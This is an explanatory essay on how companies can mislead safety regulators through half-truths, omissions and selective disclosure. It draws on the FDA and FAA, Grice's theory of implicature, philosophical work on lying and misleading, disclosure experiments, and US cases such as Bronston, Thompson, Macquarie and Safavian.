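# Half-Truths, Omissions and Selective Disclosure to Regulators

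## Why regulators depend on what companies tell them

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether companies may sell or operate products such as medicines and aircraft, and on what conditions. They usually base these decisions on evidence that the company seeking approval has produced. The company can mislead the regulator without stating anything false, by leaving out a fact that would have changed the decision or by giving it only to an official who has no part in the decision. This raises the questions of when an incomplete account is deceptive, and whether it must deceive the official who makes the decision or the agency as a whole.

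### Who produces the evidence

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it in the laboratory and on animals, and then in people. It sends the results to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the part of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that reviews drugs, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists examine the company's data and proposed label. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the centre does not test drugs itself, apart from limited research on standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. Its reviewers generally expect the company to submit two well-designed clinical trials, so that they can rule out chance or bias in the first. The second trial does not by itself reveal whether the company left out a third.

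Aircraft makers carry a similar burden. *Compliance with applicable requirements*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who applies for a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, to show that the design meets every applicable requirement. The applicant must also tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how it showed this and certify that it has complied. The FAA may inspect and fly the aircraft, but under the Code's rule on *Inspection and tests*, the applicant normally has to show compliance on several listed points before presenting the aircraft for those tests.

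For pilot training, too, the manufacturer first proposes a minimum programme, and an FAA board then tries it on people who have had no earlier training on the aircraft, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board (FSB)*. This is a real test, but it starts from the manufacturer's view of what pilots need to learn.

Regulators depend on what companies tell them largely because they have no better source. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argued in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) that manufacturers almost always know much more than government about the risks of their own products. Manufacturers run tests, hear complaints from customers and workers, and understand how they make the product. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before the government knew or could have known.

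An agency that tries to work out for itself what companies already know may fail. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the FDA, then headed by David Kessler, tried to find out whether manufacturers had added extra nicotine to cigarettes. The agency's chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times without getting useful results. They then spent weeks looking for mica particles, a possible source of added nicotine, and again found nothing useful. Kessler got much better information from people inside the industry.

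Legal powers to compel disclosure are of limited help to regulators. An agency can demand only what Congress has authorised, and the FDA had no general subpoena power during its tobacco inquiry. A company can usually contest a subpoena through several stages of administrative and judicial review. Officials must also know what to ask for, and a company answering a precise request rarely volunteers anything more.

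Firms have good reason to pass on favourable facts and lose almost nothing by withholding the others. To analyse these incentives, Coglianese and colleagues assumed that a firm either discloses truthfully and in full or discloses nothing. They acknowledged that this set aside selective and biased disclosure. The simplification suited their purpose, which was to find ways for officials to get a silent industry to share information when they are writing general rules. It fits an application for approval less well, because the regulator can withhold approval until the applicant submits something. The applicant can still choose which facts to include.

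### One agency, several decisions

"The regulator" is a simplification. Magill and Vermeule observed in *Allocating Power Within Agencies* that discussions of administrative law typically treat each agency as a single entity, although power is divided inside it. The FDA, for instance, has six centres, which cover drugs, medical and radiological devices, food and cosmetics, biologics, veterinary drugs and tobacco products, according to its *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*.

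Before a US airline can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA must decide whether the model is airworthy and how much training pilots need. The agency's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) is mainly responsible for the training decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing over the 737 MAX airliner records that "entirely different groups" made the two decisions, with different staff, structures and reporting lines.

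These groups do talk to each other. The FAA's *Aircraft Evaluation Division Duties and Responsibilities* lists consulting and coordinating with the managers of certification projects among the evaluation staff's tasks. But each office works from its own files, and a fact known to one office reaches the other only if somebody passes it on. The official who receives it may not know that a colleague in the other office needs it, particularly if it doesn't affect the official's own decision.

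### The ten tests

A company can keep a fact from a regulator in different ways. Suppose a firm makes a valve that shuts off the gas when a heater overheats. In the firm's ten tests, the valve works eight times and fails twice. The agency that must approve the valve has two offices. The design office decides whether the firm may sell it, and the installation office decides what fitters must do when they install it. In its application to the design office, the firm reports "eight successful tests".

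This is a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because it omits a fact needed to qualify it. The phrase is literally true, since eight tests did succeed. But an official who reads it will probably suppose that the firm ran only eight tests, and will credit the valve with a perfect record when it failed one time in five.

If the firm had written "the valve passed every test", it would have lied, because it knew that was false. The official would have ended up with much the same mistaken belief. A liar states the falsehood directly, while someone telling a half-truth makes true statements and leaves the reader to draw the false conclusion.

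Now suppose that the firm submits the valve's drawings, dimensions and materials, all correct, but does not mention testing. This is a pure omission, because the silence does not make anything the firm said misleading. The official knows that the file contains no test results and can ask for them. If the firm also wrote that the valve "performs reliably", the omission would become a half-truth, because that claim would be misleading without mention of the two failures.

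In active concealment, the firm goes further and acts to stop the official from finding the fact. It might tear two pages out of the test log before an inspector arrives, or relabel the failures as "calibration runs". It can do this without making any statement about its tests. Concealment leaves the official worse off than a pure omission would, because asking the right question or opening the right cabinet no longer helps.

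Finally, suppose the firm gives the design office the log of all ten tests but tells the installation office only about "eight successful tests". This is selective disclosure, which means giving a fact to some recipients and withholding it from others who also have a use for it. The official who writes the fitting instructions does not know about the failures, and might otherwise have required a backup valve or a yearly inspection.

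Selective disclosure can overlap with half-truths and omissions. The firm told the installation office a half-truth. If it had sent that office nothing about testing, that would have been a pure omission, even though the firm was fully frank with the design office. The term describes only which offices a firm told, so it doesn't settle whether the firm deceived anyone. A firm might honestly believe that the two offices share their files, or it might have worked out that they don't.

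### The laws and their vocabulary

Four US federal laws come up repeatedly in disputes of this kind. "18 U.S.C." means title 18 of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

- Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) includes an agreement to obstruct a lawful government function by deceit, even where the government loses no money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *923. 18 U.S.C. § 371—Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*.
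- The law on false statements and concealment (18 U.S.C. 1001) applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter, and separately to anyone who conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", in the words of the U.S. Code.
- Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2021), is the use of interstate electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences.
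- The False Claims Act (31 U.S.C. 3729), a civil law found in the U.S. Code under *False claims* and the subject of the Supreme Court's decision in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty.

The False Claims Act concerns payment, and the valve firm wants permission, so the Act would apply only if the firm also sought government money, for instance by selling valves to a public body. Section 371 has no such limit, but it requires at least two people to agree on the deceit, so it would not cover a manager who trimmed the test results alone.

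Arguments under these laws often concern whether a fact is material, meaning that it could affect the decision of the person or body addressed. Two failures in ten tests could affect almost any decision about a safety valve, unlike the colour of the test bench. Under the U.S. False Claims Act, a fact is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. An omitted fact can therefore be material even if the omission did not change an official's decision.

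Scienter is the state of mind that fraud law requires, usually knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of it. A manager who knew about the two failures and deleted them to secure approval acted with scienter, unlike a clerk who copied "eight successful tests" from an internal summary in good faith. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, and it requires no proof of a specific intent to defraud. A manager who told the laboratory not to send up any bad results could therefore meet this definition.

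A duty to speak is a legal obligation to disclose a fact even if the company has made no statement about it. If a regulation required every applicant to report every test, the valve firm could no longer defend its pure omission by arguing that it had said nothing misleading. A duty to correct is an obligation to revise an earlier statement once the speaker learns that it was wrong or no longer holds. Suppose the firm had run only eight tests when it applied, all of them successful, and the valve failed two more the following week. The report was honest and complete when filed, but a duty to correct would require the firm to tell the agency about the two failures.

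Imputation is the legal rule that treats what an employee or agent knows as known by the organisation. It matters when the engineer who saw the valve fail never read the application and the employee who wrote it never heard about the failures. A related rule makes a company answer for what its people do. In its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing accepted responsibility under US law for the acts of its officers, directors, employees and agents. Imputation can also matter for agencies. The design office has the full log of ten tests, and if its knowledge counts as the agency's, the firm can argue that it hid nothing from the regulator, even though the official who wrote the fitting instructions never learned that the valve had failed.

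## How an accurate statement can deceive

The official who reads "eight successful tests" concludes that the valve has no known failures, though the firm never wrote that. The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer things a speaker has not said, and his account shows that a half-truth deceives through this inference.

### What the reader fills in

Grice observed that people in conversation are usually cooperating to some degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he based his Cooperative Principle on this: speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He divided the principle into maxims. Under "quantity", speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and under "relation", they should be relevant. Other maxims cover truthfulness and clarity.

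Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, so they can work out things that nobody has said. Grice called such a message a conversational implicature. The handout *Grice's System* gives the general pattern of the reasoning, which for the valve would go roughly as follows. The firm wrote that it had run eight successful tests, in an application meant to show whether the valve is safe. Failed tests bear on that purpose at least as much as successful ones, so a firm giving all the required information would have reported any failures it knew about. This firm reported none, so it presumably knows of none. The firm can also foresee that the official will reason this way, and it did nothing to prevent it.

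The official probably won't go through these steps consciously. People draw such inferences all the time and are mostly unaware of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The official may feel as if the firm had reported that there were no failures, and so see no obvious reason to ask about them.

The firm's words alone do not imply that there were no failures. The firm could have added "and two failed ones" without contradicting itself, but not if it had written "the valve passed every test". A rough way to tell a half-truth from a lie is to check whether the original statement can still be true once the missing fact is added.

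The inference also depends on what the reader wants to know. If the agency had asked for details of successful tests so that its own laboratory could repeat them, "eight successful tests" would imply nothing about failures.

Any application leaves out nearly everything the firm knows, as Grice's second maxim of quantity requires: give no more information than is needed. A reader who trusts the firm therefore assumes that any missing fact did not matter. This makes half-truths hard to spot, because a file with a damaging omission looks much like one sensibly kept short.

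### Lies, half-truths and silence

Most philosophers would say that the valve firm did not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The firm's statement was true, and the firm believed it. A minority of writers count any statement made to deceive as a lie, even a true one, and a few also count withholding information.

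Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a belief that one knows or thinks is false. This doesn't require a false statement, so a half-truth can qualify, but only if it was deliberate and it worked. On this view, the clerk who copied "eight successful tests" in good faith misled the official without deceiving anyone. An official who already knew about the two failures would not have been deceived either, whatever the firm intended.

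Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception more broadly in a 1977 paper. They regarded a lie as a breach of faith, in which a speaker asserts something untrue to a person entitled to expect sincerity. Deception could be positive (the victim gains or keeps a false belief) or negative (the victim loses or never gains a true one), and it could happen by commission or by omission. A half-truth is positive deception by commission, because the firm's statement gives the official a false belief. Sending in drawings without mentioning tests is negative deception by omission, because the firm lets the official carry on without a true belief.

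The usual objection is that ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan also allowed deception to be unintentional. Under such a wide definition, practically every applicant deceives the regulator about something, so the word becomes much less useful for identifying misconduct.

Jennifer Saul, who published a book on the subject in 2012, holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they take themselves to be vouching for its truth. Half-truths fall outside this definition, and Saul classes them as misleading. Whether someone has lied therefore depends partly on what counts as "saying" something. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) explains that, under Saul's rule, context becomes part of what a person says only when the words alone would not express anything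 true or false. For example, a child who answers a question about homework with "I've finished" has said that the homework is finished, and may have lied.

Under this rule, the wording of an official form can determine whether a firm's answer is a lie. If the design office's form asks "How many tests did you run?" and the firm enters "eight", it has lied, because the number only has meaning as an answer to the question, so the firm has said that it ran eight tests. If the form instead provides an empty box headed "Evidence of reliability", the firm can write "we ran eight successful tests" without lying by Saul's standard.

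Thomas Carson was readier than most to treat silence as deception. In a 2010 book, he held that withholding information can deceive where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption but does not mention it, leaving the client to believe wrongly that no more tax can be saved. If the design office clearly expects test results with every application, then by Carson's reasoning even the firm's pure omission would be deceptive.

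In his review of *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James Mahon questions whether a duty to inform proves an intention to deceive. An adviser can fail in that duty without intending the client to believe anything false. Similarly, in law, breaching a duty to speak does not by itself prove scienter, because a firm can break a reporting rule through confusion.

A half-truth contains both a statement and an omission, and philosophers classify it differently depending on which they think matters more. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, groups half-truths with other deceptive omissions. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, considers deliberate misleading very close to lying, and both very different from merely not telling people something. Lycan's grouping fits the valve case better, because "eight successful tests" gives an answer and so removes the reason to look further.

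### Does it matter who draws the inference?

Many people feel that the firm would have behaved worse if it had written "the valve passed every test". A character in the philosophical dialogue *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints* gives a common reason: a liar causes the error, but in other kinds of deception the error is "up to" the people deceived.

1. A liar states the falsehood, and the listener only has to believe it.
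2. Someone who misleads states a truth, and the listener infers the falsehood from it.
3. People are partly responsible for the conclusions they infer.
4. A deceiver who shares responsibility with the victim does less wrong than one who bears all of it.
5. So misleading is less wrong than lying, other things being equal.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, draws on Saul and the philosopher Jonathan Adler to reject the third and fourth steps. Listeners do not choose to draw these inferences in the way the third step supposes. Conversation depends on people assuming that others are cooperating, and listeners are obliged to make that assumption. The fourth step fails because a harm does not generally become less bad as the victim's share of responsibility grows, just as taking a bicycle is still theft when the owner left it unlocked.

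Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie rather than mislead, except in certain very special contexts. As Barber explains the reasoning, any moral difference between lying and misleading would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and motive can be identical, and the method differs only in whether the speaker states the falsehood or implies it. Barber compares this to the difference between a gun and a dagger. One of Saul's exceptions is testimony under oath, where lying can be worse than misleading. That could matter for regulators, since applicants often certify what they submit, but it doesn't settle how far literal truth should protect them in court.

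Clea Rees argues in *Better Lie* that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar relies on the listener to accept what the liar asserts. Someone who misleads also relies on the listener to work out what the speaker implies, and so exploits more of the listener's trust.

Webber nevertheless thinks lying is worse because it does more damage to a speaker's credibility. People who learn that someone has misled them without lying can no longer trust what that person implies, but they can still trust direct answers. They can ask about the implied point, or ask whether the speaker knows of any other relevant facts. After a lie, they cannot rely on the answers either. Barber objects that this does not establish a moral difference, because killing with a Luger is no worse than killing with a gun, even though the first always involves the second and not the other way round. The comparison seems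 a little unfair to Webber, who is concerned with how far others can still rely on an exposed deceiver for information.

In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler defends the distinction between lying and misleading on grounds of fairness. Words keep their meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness. Liars take advantage of this convention while breaking it, whereas people who merely mislead still follow it.

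These arguments are mostly about ordinary conversation. Officials review applications as part of their job, and they can ask every applicant Webber's general question by printing it on the form. An official who never asks it arguably bears more responsibility than a friend would, but the official usually has no better source of information than the firm.

An official's carelessness does not make the firm much less blameworthy. It is a failure towards the public, and the firm still set out to exploit it. The people most at risk are those who will live with the heater. They never read the application or inferred anything from it, so the argument from shared responsibility does not apply to them.

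### Why silence should give a firm away

Grice's reader assumes that the firm is trying to help. Economists have described a more suspicious reader, who should be much harder to fool. The idea goes back to two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five firms each tested a valve ten times, and the valves passed ten, nine, eight, seven and six tests. Each firm can send the official its complete log, which the official can verify, or send nothing. The official knows the five scores but not which silent firm has which score, and therefore rates every silent firm at the average for the silent group. Each firm wants the highest possible rating.

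If all five firms stay silent, the official rates each of them at the average, eight. The firms with ten and nine do better by sending their logs, so they do. That leaves firms with eight, seven and six, which average seven, so the firm with eight discloses too. The last two average 6.5, so the firm with seven also discloses. Only the firm with six stays silent, and the official can work out its score from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

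Half-truths should fail for the same reason. A fully sceptical official would read "eight successful tests" in the worst way the words allow, as eight successes and an unknown number of failures. The valve firm would do better to send the whole log, because eight passes out of ten is better than what the official would otherwise assume.

This result depends on assumptions that often fail when a firm deals with a regulator. One is that the official knows the firm has the information. Suppose instead that each firm has only an even chance of having tested its valve, and that untested valves would score eight on average. Firms with scores of eight or more still disclose. Firms with scores of seven or six can now stay silent, because the official can't distinguish them from firms that had nothing to report. The official's best estimate for a silent firm is about 7.6.

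The official must also be able to verify that a disclosure is complete. He or she can fairly easily check the eight tests in a log, but can't tell from the log that the firm left out a ninth and tenth. The firm and the official also both need to know which facts are bad news. A failed safety valve obviously is, but an official may not recognise the importance of an unfamiliar design detail, and so may not notice if it is missing.

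In the example, the firm with seven gains half a point by disclosing, which would hardly persuade it if competitors or people suing it might also see the log. The official also has to be free to act on suspicion, but someone who refuses an application normally has to give reasons, and "you may be hiding something" is a weak one. The simple model also has only one reader, and deciding what to disclose is harder for a firm that faces two offices with different decisions to make.

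### How people behave in experiments

Even when the other conditions for unravelling hold, readers must be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more credulous receivers had reason to withhold more.

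People need feedback to learn what silence means, which is a bad sign for safety regulation. Players in a laboratory can learn from one round to the next what others withheld, but an official who approves a valve may hear nothing more about it for years, or ever, unless there is an accident. An article on VoxEU, a site for economic research, suggests that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Officials might need the same help.

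Silence is also easier for a reader to notice, because it leaves a visible gap. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the speaker fills that gap with something true. They define "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression, which includes deliberate half-truths.

In the main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated with a buyer who was really a trained assistant. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer planned to develop it commercially, and the sellers asked whether that was the plan. Some buyers admitted it, and some lied and said they would build housing. Others gave truthful evasions, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterward, the sellers learned the truth and rated the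 buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

| Buyer's answer | Average price the seller would accept | Sellers who expected commercial development | Honesty rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Half-truth | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The half-truth misled nearly as many sellers as the lie, and Rogers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on any of these measures. With only 80 sellers, they could easily have missed a difference of two or three million dollars in price. But the gap between either deception and the truth was large, even though the sellers had asked a direct question.

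People seem to find half-truths easier to tell than lies. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie, while the other could tell the truth or a half-truth, that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in extreme cold. The chance of a sale, which earned a $1 bonus, was 80% with the lie, 60% with the half-truth and 30% with the truth. Although the half-truth was less likely to earn the bonus than the lie, 71% of participants who had the option of a half-truth chose it, compared with 55% of those who had the option of lying.

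The researchers also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they used half-truths in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of outright lies. Nearly a third considered their half-truths honest, compared with 5% who considered their lies honest.

The survey warrants some caution because Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data, three of the other authors say that Gino helped collect the data for this survey but not for any of the paper's other studies. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, did not know.

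The other studies also found that speakers judge half-truths more kindly than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to take the part of either the seller or the buyer of a used car and to rate the seller's ethics after the same half-truth. On a seven-point scale, the sellers gave themselves 3.4 and the buyers gave them 2.5. When 98 pairs negotiated live online, buyers told to use half-truths rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly used a half-truth anyway.

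If people who write regulatory submissions think the same way, some will send half-truths without feeling dishonest. That may be harder when they are answering a direct question. In a final experiment, 255 participants imagined telling a car buyer a half-truth about the engine. They rated their own ethics at 2.7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if they had volunteered the half-truth.

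## Where the law separates half-truths from silence

People judge their own half-truths more harshly when they are answering a direct question. But US perjury law is more lenient toward a witness in that situation, because courts expect the questioner to notice an evasive answer and ask again.

### Literal truth as a defence

Samuel Bronston's company made films in Europe and had 37 foreign bank accounts in 1962. The company sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964, and two years later a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and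 cheques totalling more than $180,000.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and an appeals court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in Bronston v. United States (1973). The justices accepted that his answer implied he had never had a personal account, and that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably take it that way. But the perjury statute punishes a witness for stating something he does not believe, and it does not mention implying it. Grice's theory explains how the answer misled the lawyer, but the lawyer's inference does not make the answer perjury under this statute.

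The Court's main reason was practical. The lawyer asked about the man, got an answer about the company, and should have noticed the mismatch. One more question could have cleared it up. Honest witnesses also give unresponsive answers when they are nervous or have misunderstood the question. If juries could convict them for an "intent to mislead", people might become reluctant to testify.

Two footnotes limit the ruling. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because the truth of an answer depends on the question. It added that the answer would not alert the questioner that anything was missing. Saul's rule would give the same result.

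The other footnote explains why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about false impressions built from true statements. In fraud, the person making the statements usually "selects and arranges" them, whereas lawyers and judges largely control what a witness gets to disclose. A company that writes its own application is mostly in the position of the suspected fraudster, because although the official can send back questions, the company decides what goes into the file and in what order. Bronston therefore protects an engineer answering an investigator's questions under oath more than it protects the firm that employs the engineer.

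A misleading speaker may also escape liability because of how the offence is worded, as in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, and later another $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting its loans. Thompson received an invoice for $269,120.58, covering all three loans and the interest, and telephoned to dispute it. He said he had "no idea" where the figure came from and thought he had borrowed $110,000.

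Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. 1014, which prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted him, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction. The court did not decide whether his statement was false, because it thought a misleading statement was enough.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. "False" means "not true", and a misleading statement can be true. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of those patients died. Congress had used the phrase "false or misleading" in many other laws, including criminal ones, but none of the older provisions it merged into section 1014 in 1948 contained the word "misleading".

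The justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's statements false in context. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" In a separate opinion, Justice Alito imagined a mother who finds only crumbs on a plate that had held twelve cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. If the girl ate all twelve and says "I ate three", her words are literally true, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false.

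Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that are merely misleading. Under his approach, many half-truths could still count as false statements. The ruling also covers only section 1014. The general law on false statements to the government, 18 U.S.C. 1001, prohibits statements that are "false, fictitious, or fraudulent", and the Court did not decide whether a true statement can be fraudulent.

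### Two streets out of three

Courts have long been less forgiving of half-truths in disputes over contracts. In Junius Construction v. Cohen (1931), the New York Court of Appeals considered the sale of a plot in Queens. In the contract, the seller warned the buyer that the official map showed two streets, Weisse Avenue and Acton Street, which the city might open along the edges of the plot. The seller left out a third, Rutledge Street, which would have cut the plot roughly in half. The buyer, which wanted to build a factory there, found Rutledge Street in the public records before the sale closed, refused to complete the purchase and sued for its deposit.

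The buyer won. The judges held that once the seller chose to mention the planned streets, the seller "could not fairly stop half way" by listing the two unimportant ones and leaving out the one that mattered. The list amounted to a tacit statement that no other planned street would seriously affect the land. The judges declined to say whether the seller had a duty to mention the streets at all.

The buyer could cancel the contract whether the seller had left out Rutledge Street deliberately or by mistake, because even an innocent misrepresentation can entitle a buyer to cancel. A claim of fraud would have required proof of what the seller knew. The buyer could cancel despite having consulted the public map. Other courts have taken a similar view of half-truths. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the highest court in Massachusetts wrote that they "may be as actionable as whole lies".

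If the seller had listed no streets, his silence would have been a pure omission, and the Court of Appeals left open how it would have treated that. The US Supreme Court considered a pure omission in a securities case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in bulk, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

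Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), a securities-fraud rule. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken a separate regulation, Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their business. The appeals court held that failing to report such a trend could support a fraud claim on its own.

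The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view. A court must identify a statement before it can ask whether the missing fact made that statement misleading. The rule therefore covers half-truths, which the justices defined in words from Escobar, but not pure omissions. Mann, in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts*, quotes Justice Sotomayor's example of a child who ate a whole cake. If he does not tell his parents, he has made a pure omission, but if he tells them he "had dessert", he has told a half-truth.

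All three children leave their parents with an incomplete account of what they ate, but the law may treat them differently. Alito's daughter is worse off than the other two because she gave an arguably false answer to her mother's direct question.

Moab and the US government, which supported it, also argued, in a way Grice would have recognised, that investors know companies must report important trends, so when a company reports none, they infer that there are none. The Court did not deny that investors reason this way, but answered that accepting the argument would read the words "statements made" out of the rule and turn a law about fraud into one about disclosure. Congress had written a disclosure law elsewhere, in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable if a registration statement omits a fact that they had to include, whether or not the omission misleads anyone.

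### When silence is enough

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds a court only where the court adopts it. Under the half-truth rule in Section 529, a statement that is true as far as it goes is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that what it leaves out makes it materially misleading.

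Section 551 deals with silence. It treats someone who keeps quiet about a fact as if he or she had denied it, but only if that person had a duty to disclose it. In a business transaction, the duty covers:

- facts that the other party is entitled to know because of a relationship of trust, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary
- facts needed to stop a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading
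- new information that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading, even though it was true, or the speaker believed it, at the time
- the falsity of something the speaker never expected anyone to act on, once the speaker learns that the other party is about to do so
- facts basic to the deal, if the speaker knows that the other party is mistaken about them and would reasonably expect to be told.

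The duty to speak was narrower in older law. In *Goldfinger v. Doherty* (1934), a New York court observed that judges had ordinarily limited this duty to relationships of trust and contracts that called for disclosure.

The third item in the list, the duty to correct, covers a seller who honestly says that a roof is sound and learns before the sale closes that it was already leaking. It also covers a seller whose sound roof starts to leak before closing. Federal courts have not always treated the two situations alike. In Stransky v. Cummins Engine (1995), a securities case, the Seventh Circuit accepted that a company must correct a statement that turns out to have been wrong when the company made it, but rejected a duty to update forecasts that later events had made inaccurate.

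These rules developed for people who do business with each other and sue over their losses. An agency that approves a valve has not bought anything, so it can seldom use them. For the government, the ban on concealment in section 1001 is the more important law on silence.

The leading case on its limits is *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (2008), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2002 David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. The lobbyist Jack Abramoff was asking him about two GSA properties. Safavian gave Abramoff internal information, edited his letters to the agency and set up a meeting.

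Abramoff also invited Safavian on a golfing trip to Scotland by private jet. Safavian asked the agency's ethics officer whether he could accept the flight, describing his host as a lobbyist with "no business before GSA". He did not mention the help he had been giving Abramoff. The officer said he could accept. A jury later convicted Safavian of concealing that help, both from the ethics officer and from an investigator who looked into the trip.

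The D.C. Circuit reversed those convictions because Safavian had no legal duty to disclose the help. Employees consult ethics officers voluntarily, and the regulation on ethics advice only provides that those who disclose everything relevant and follow the advice in good faith will not face discipline. The government's general standards of conduct, such as making an "honest effort", were too vague for an employee to know which facts to reveal. A criminal law has to give fair warning, so a duty to disclose must come from "specific requirements for disclosure of specific information".

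Prosecutors had also argued that anyone who starts speaking to the government must disclose every relevant fact. The judges replied that section 1001 does not make people "choose between saying everything and saying nothing". Lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully without volunteering more, and under the government's principle, clients who followed that advice could have faced prosecution.

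Prosecutors also charged Safavian over his claim that Abramoff had no business with the agency. He said he had used "business" as contracting specialists do, to mean an actual contract. The judges held that literal truth in this sense would be a complete defence under the part of section 1001 he was charged under. They ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard from an expert on the usage. They thought literal truth might not be a complete defence to obstructing an investigation, because the definition of that offence expressly includes misleading statements and withholding information. At the second trial a jury convicted Safavian of obstruction and false statements, and the D.C. Circuit upheld those convictions in 2011.

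A later case is closer to an application for approval. Gregory Craig was a Washington lawyer whose firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice asked about his dealings with the press over the report to find out whether he had to register as a foreign agent. Prosecutors alleged that he left out important contacts with reporters to avoid registering. Craig cited Safavian to argue that he had no duty to mention those contacts.

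In *United States of America v. Gregory B. Craig* (2019), a federal trial judge let the charge go ahead. The registration law and its form specified what foreign agents had to reveal, and the department had asked focused questions. Once Craig chose to answer them, and then to dispute the department's decision, he had to be "both truthful and complete".

Craig was acquitted at trial, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the judge had gone further than the Safavian decision allows. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) nevertheless advised companies making voluntary disclosures to check whether they had left out facts they might have a legal duty to include. A firm seeking approval has more reason to worry than Safavian did, because it wants a decision in its favour and the agency's forms and regulations often specify what it must submit.

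### Four versions of one application

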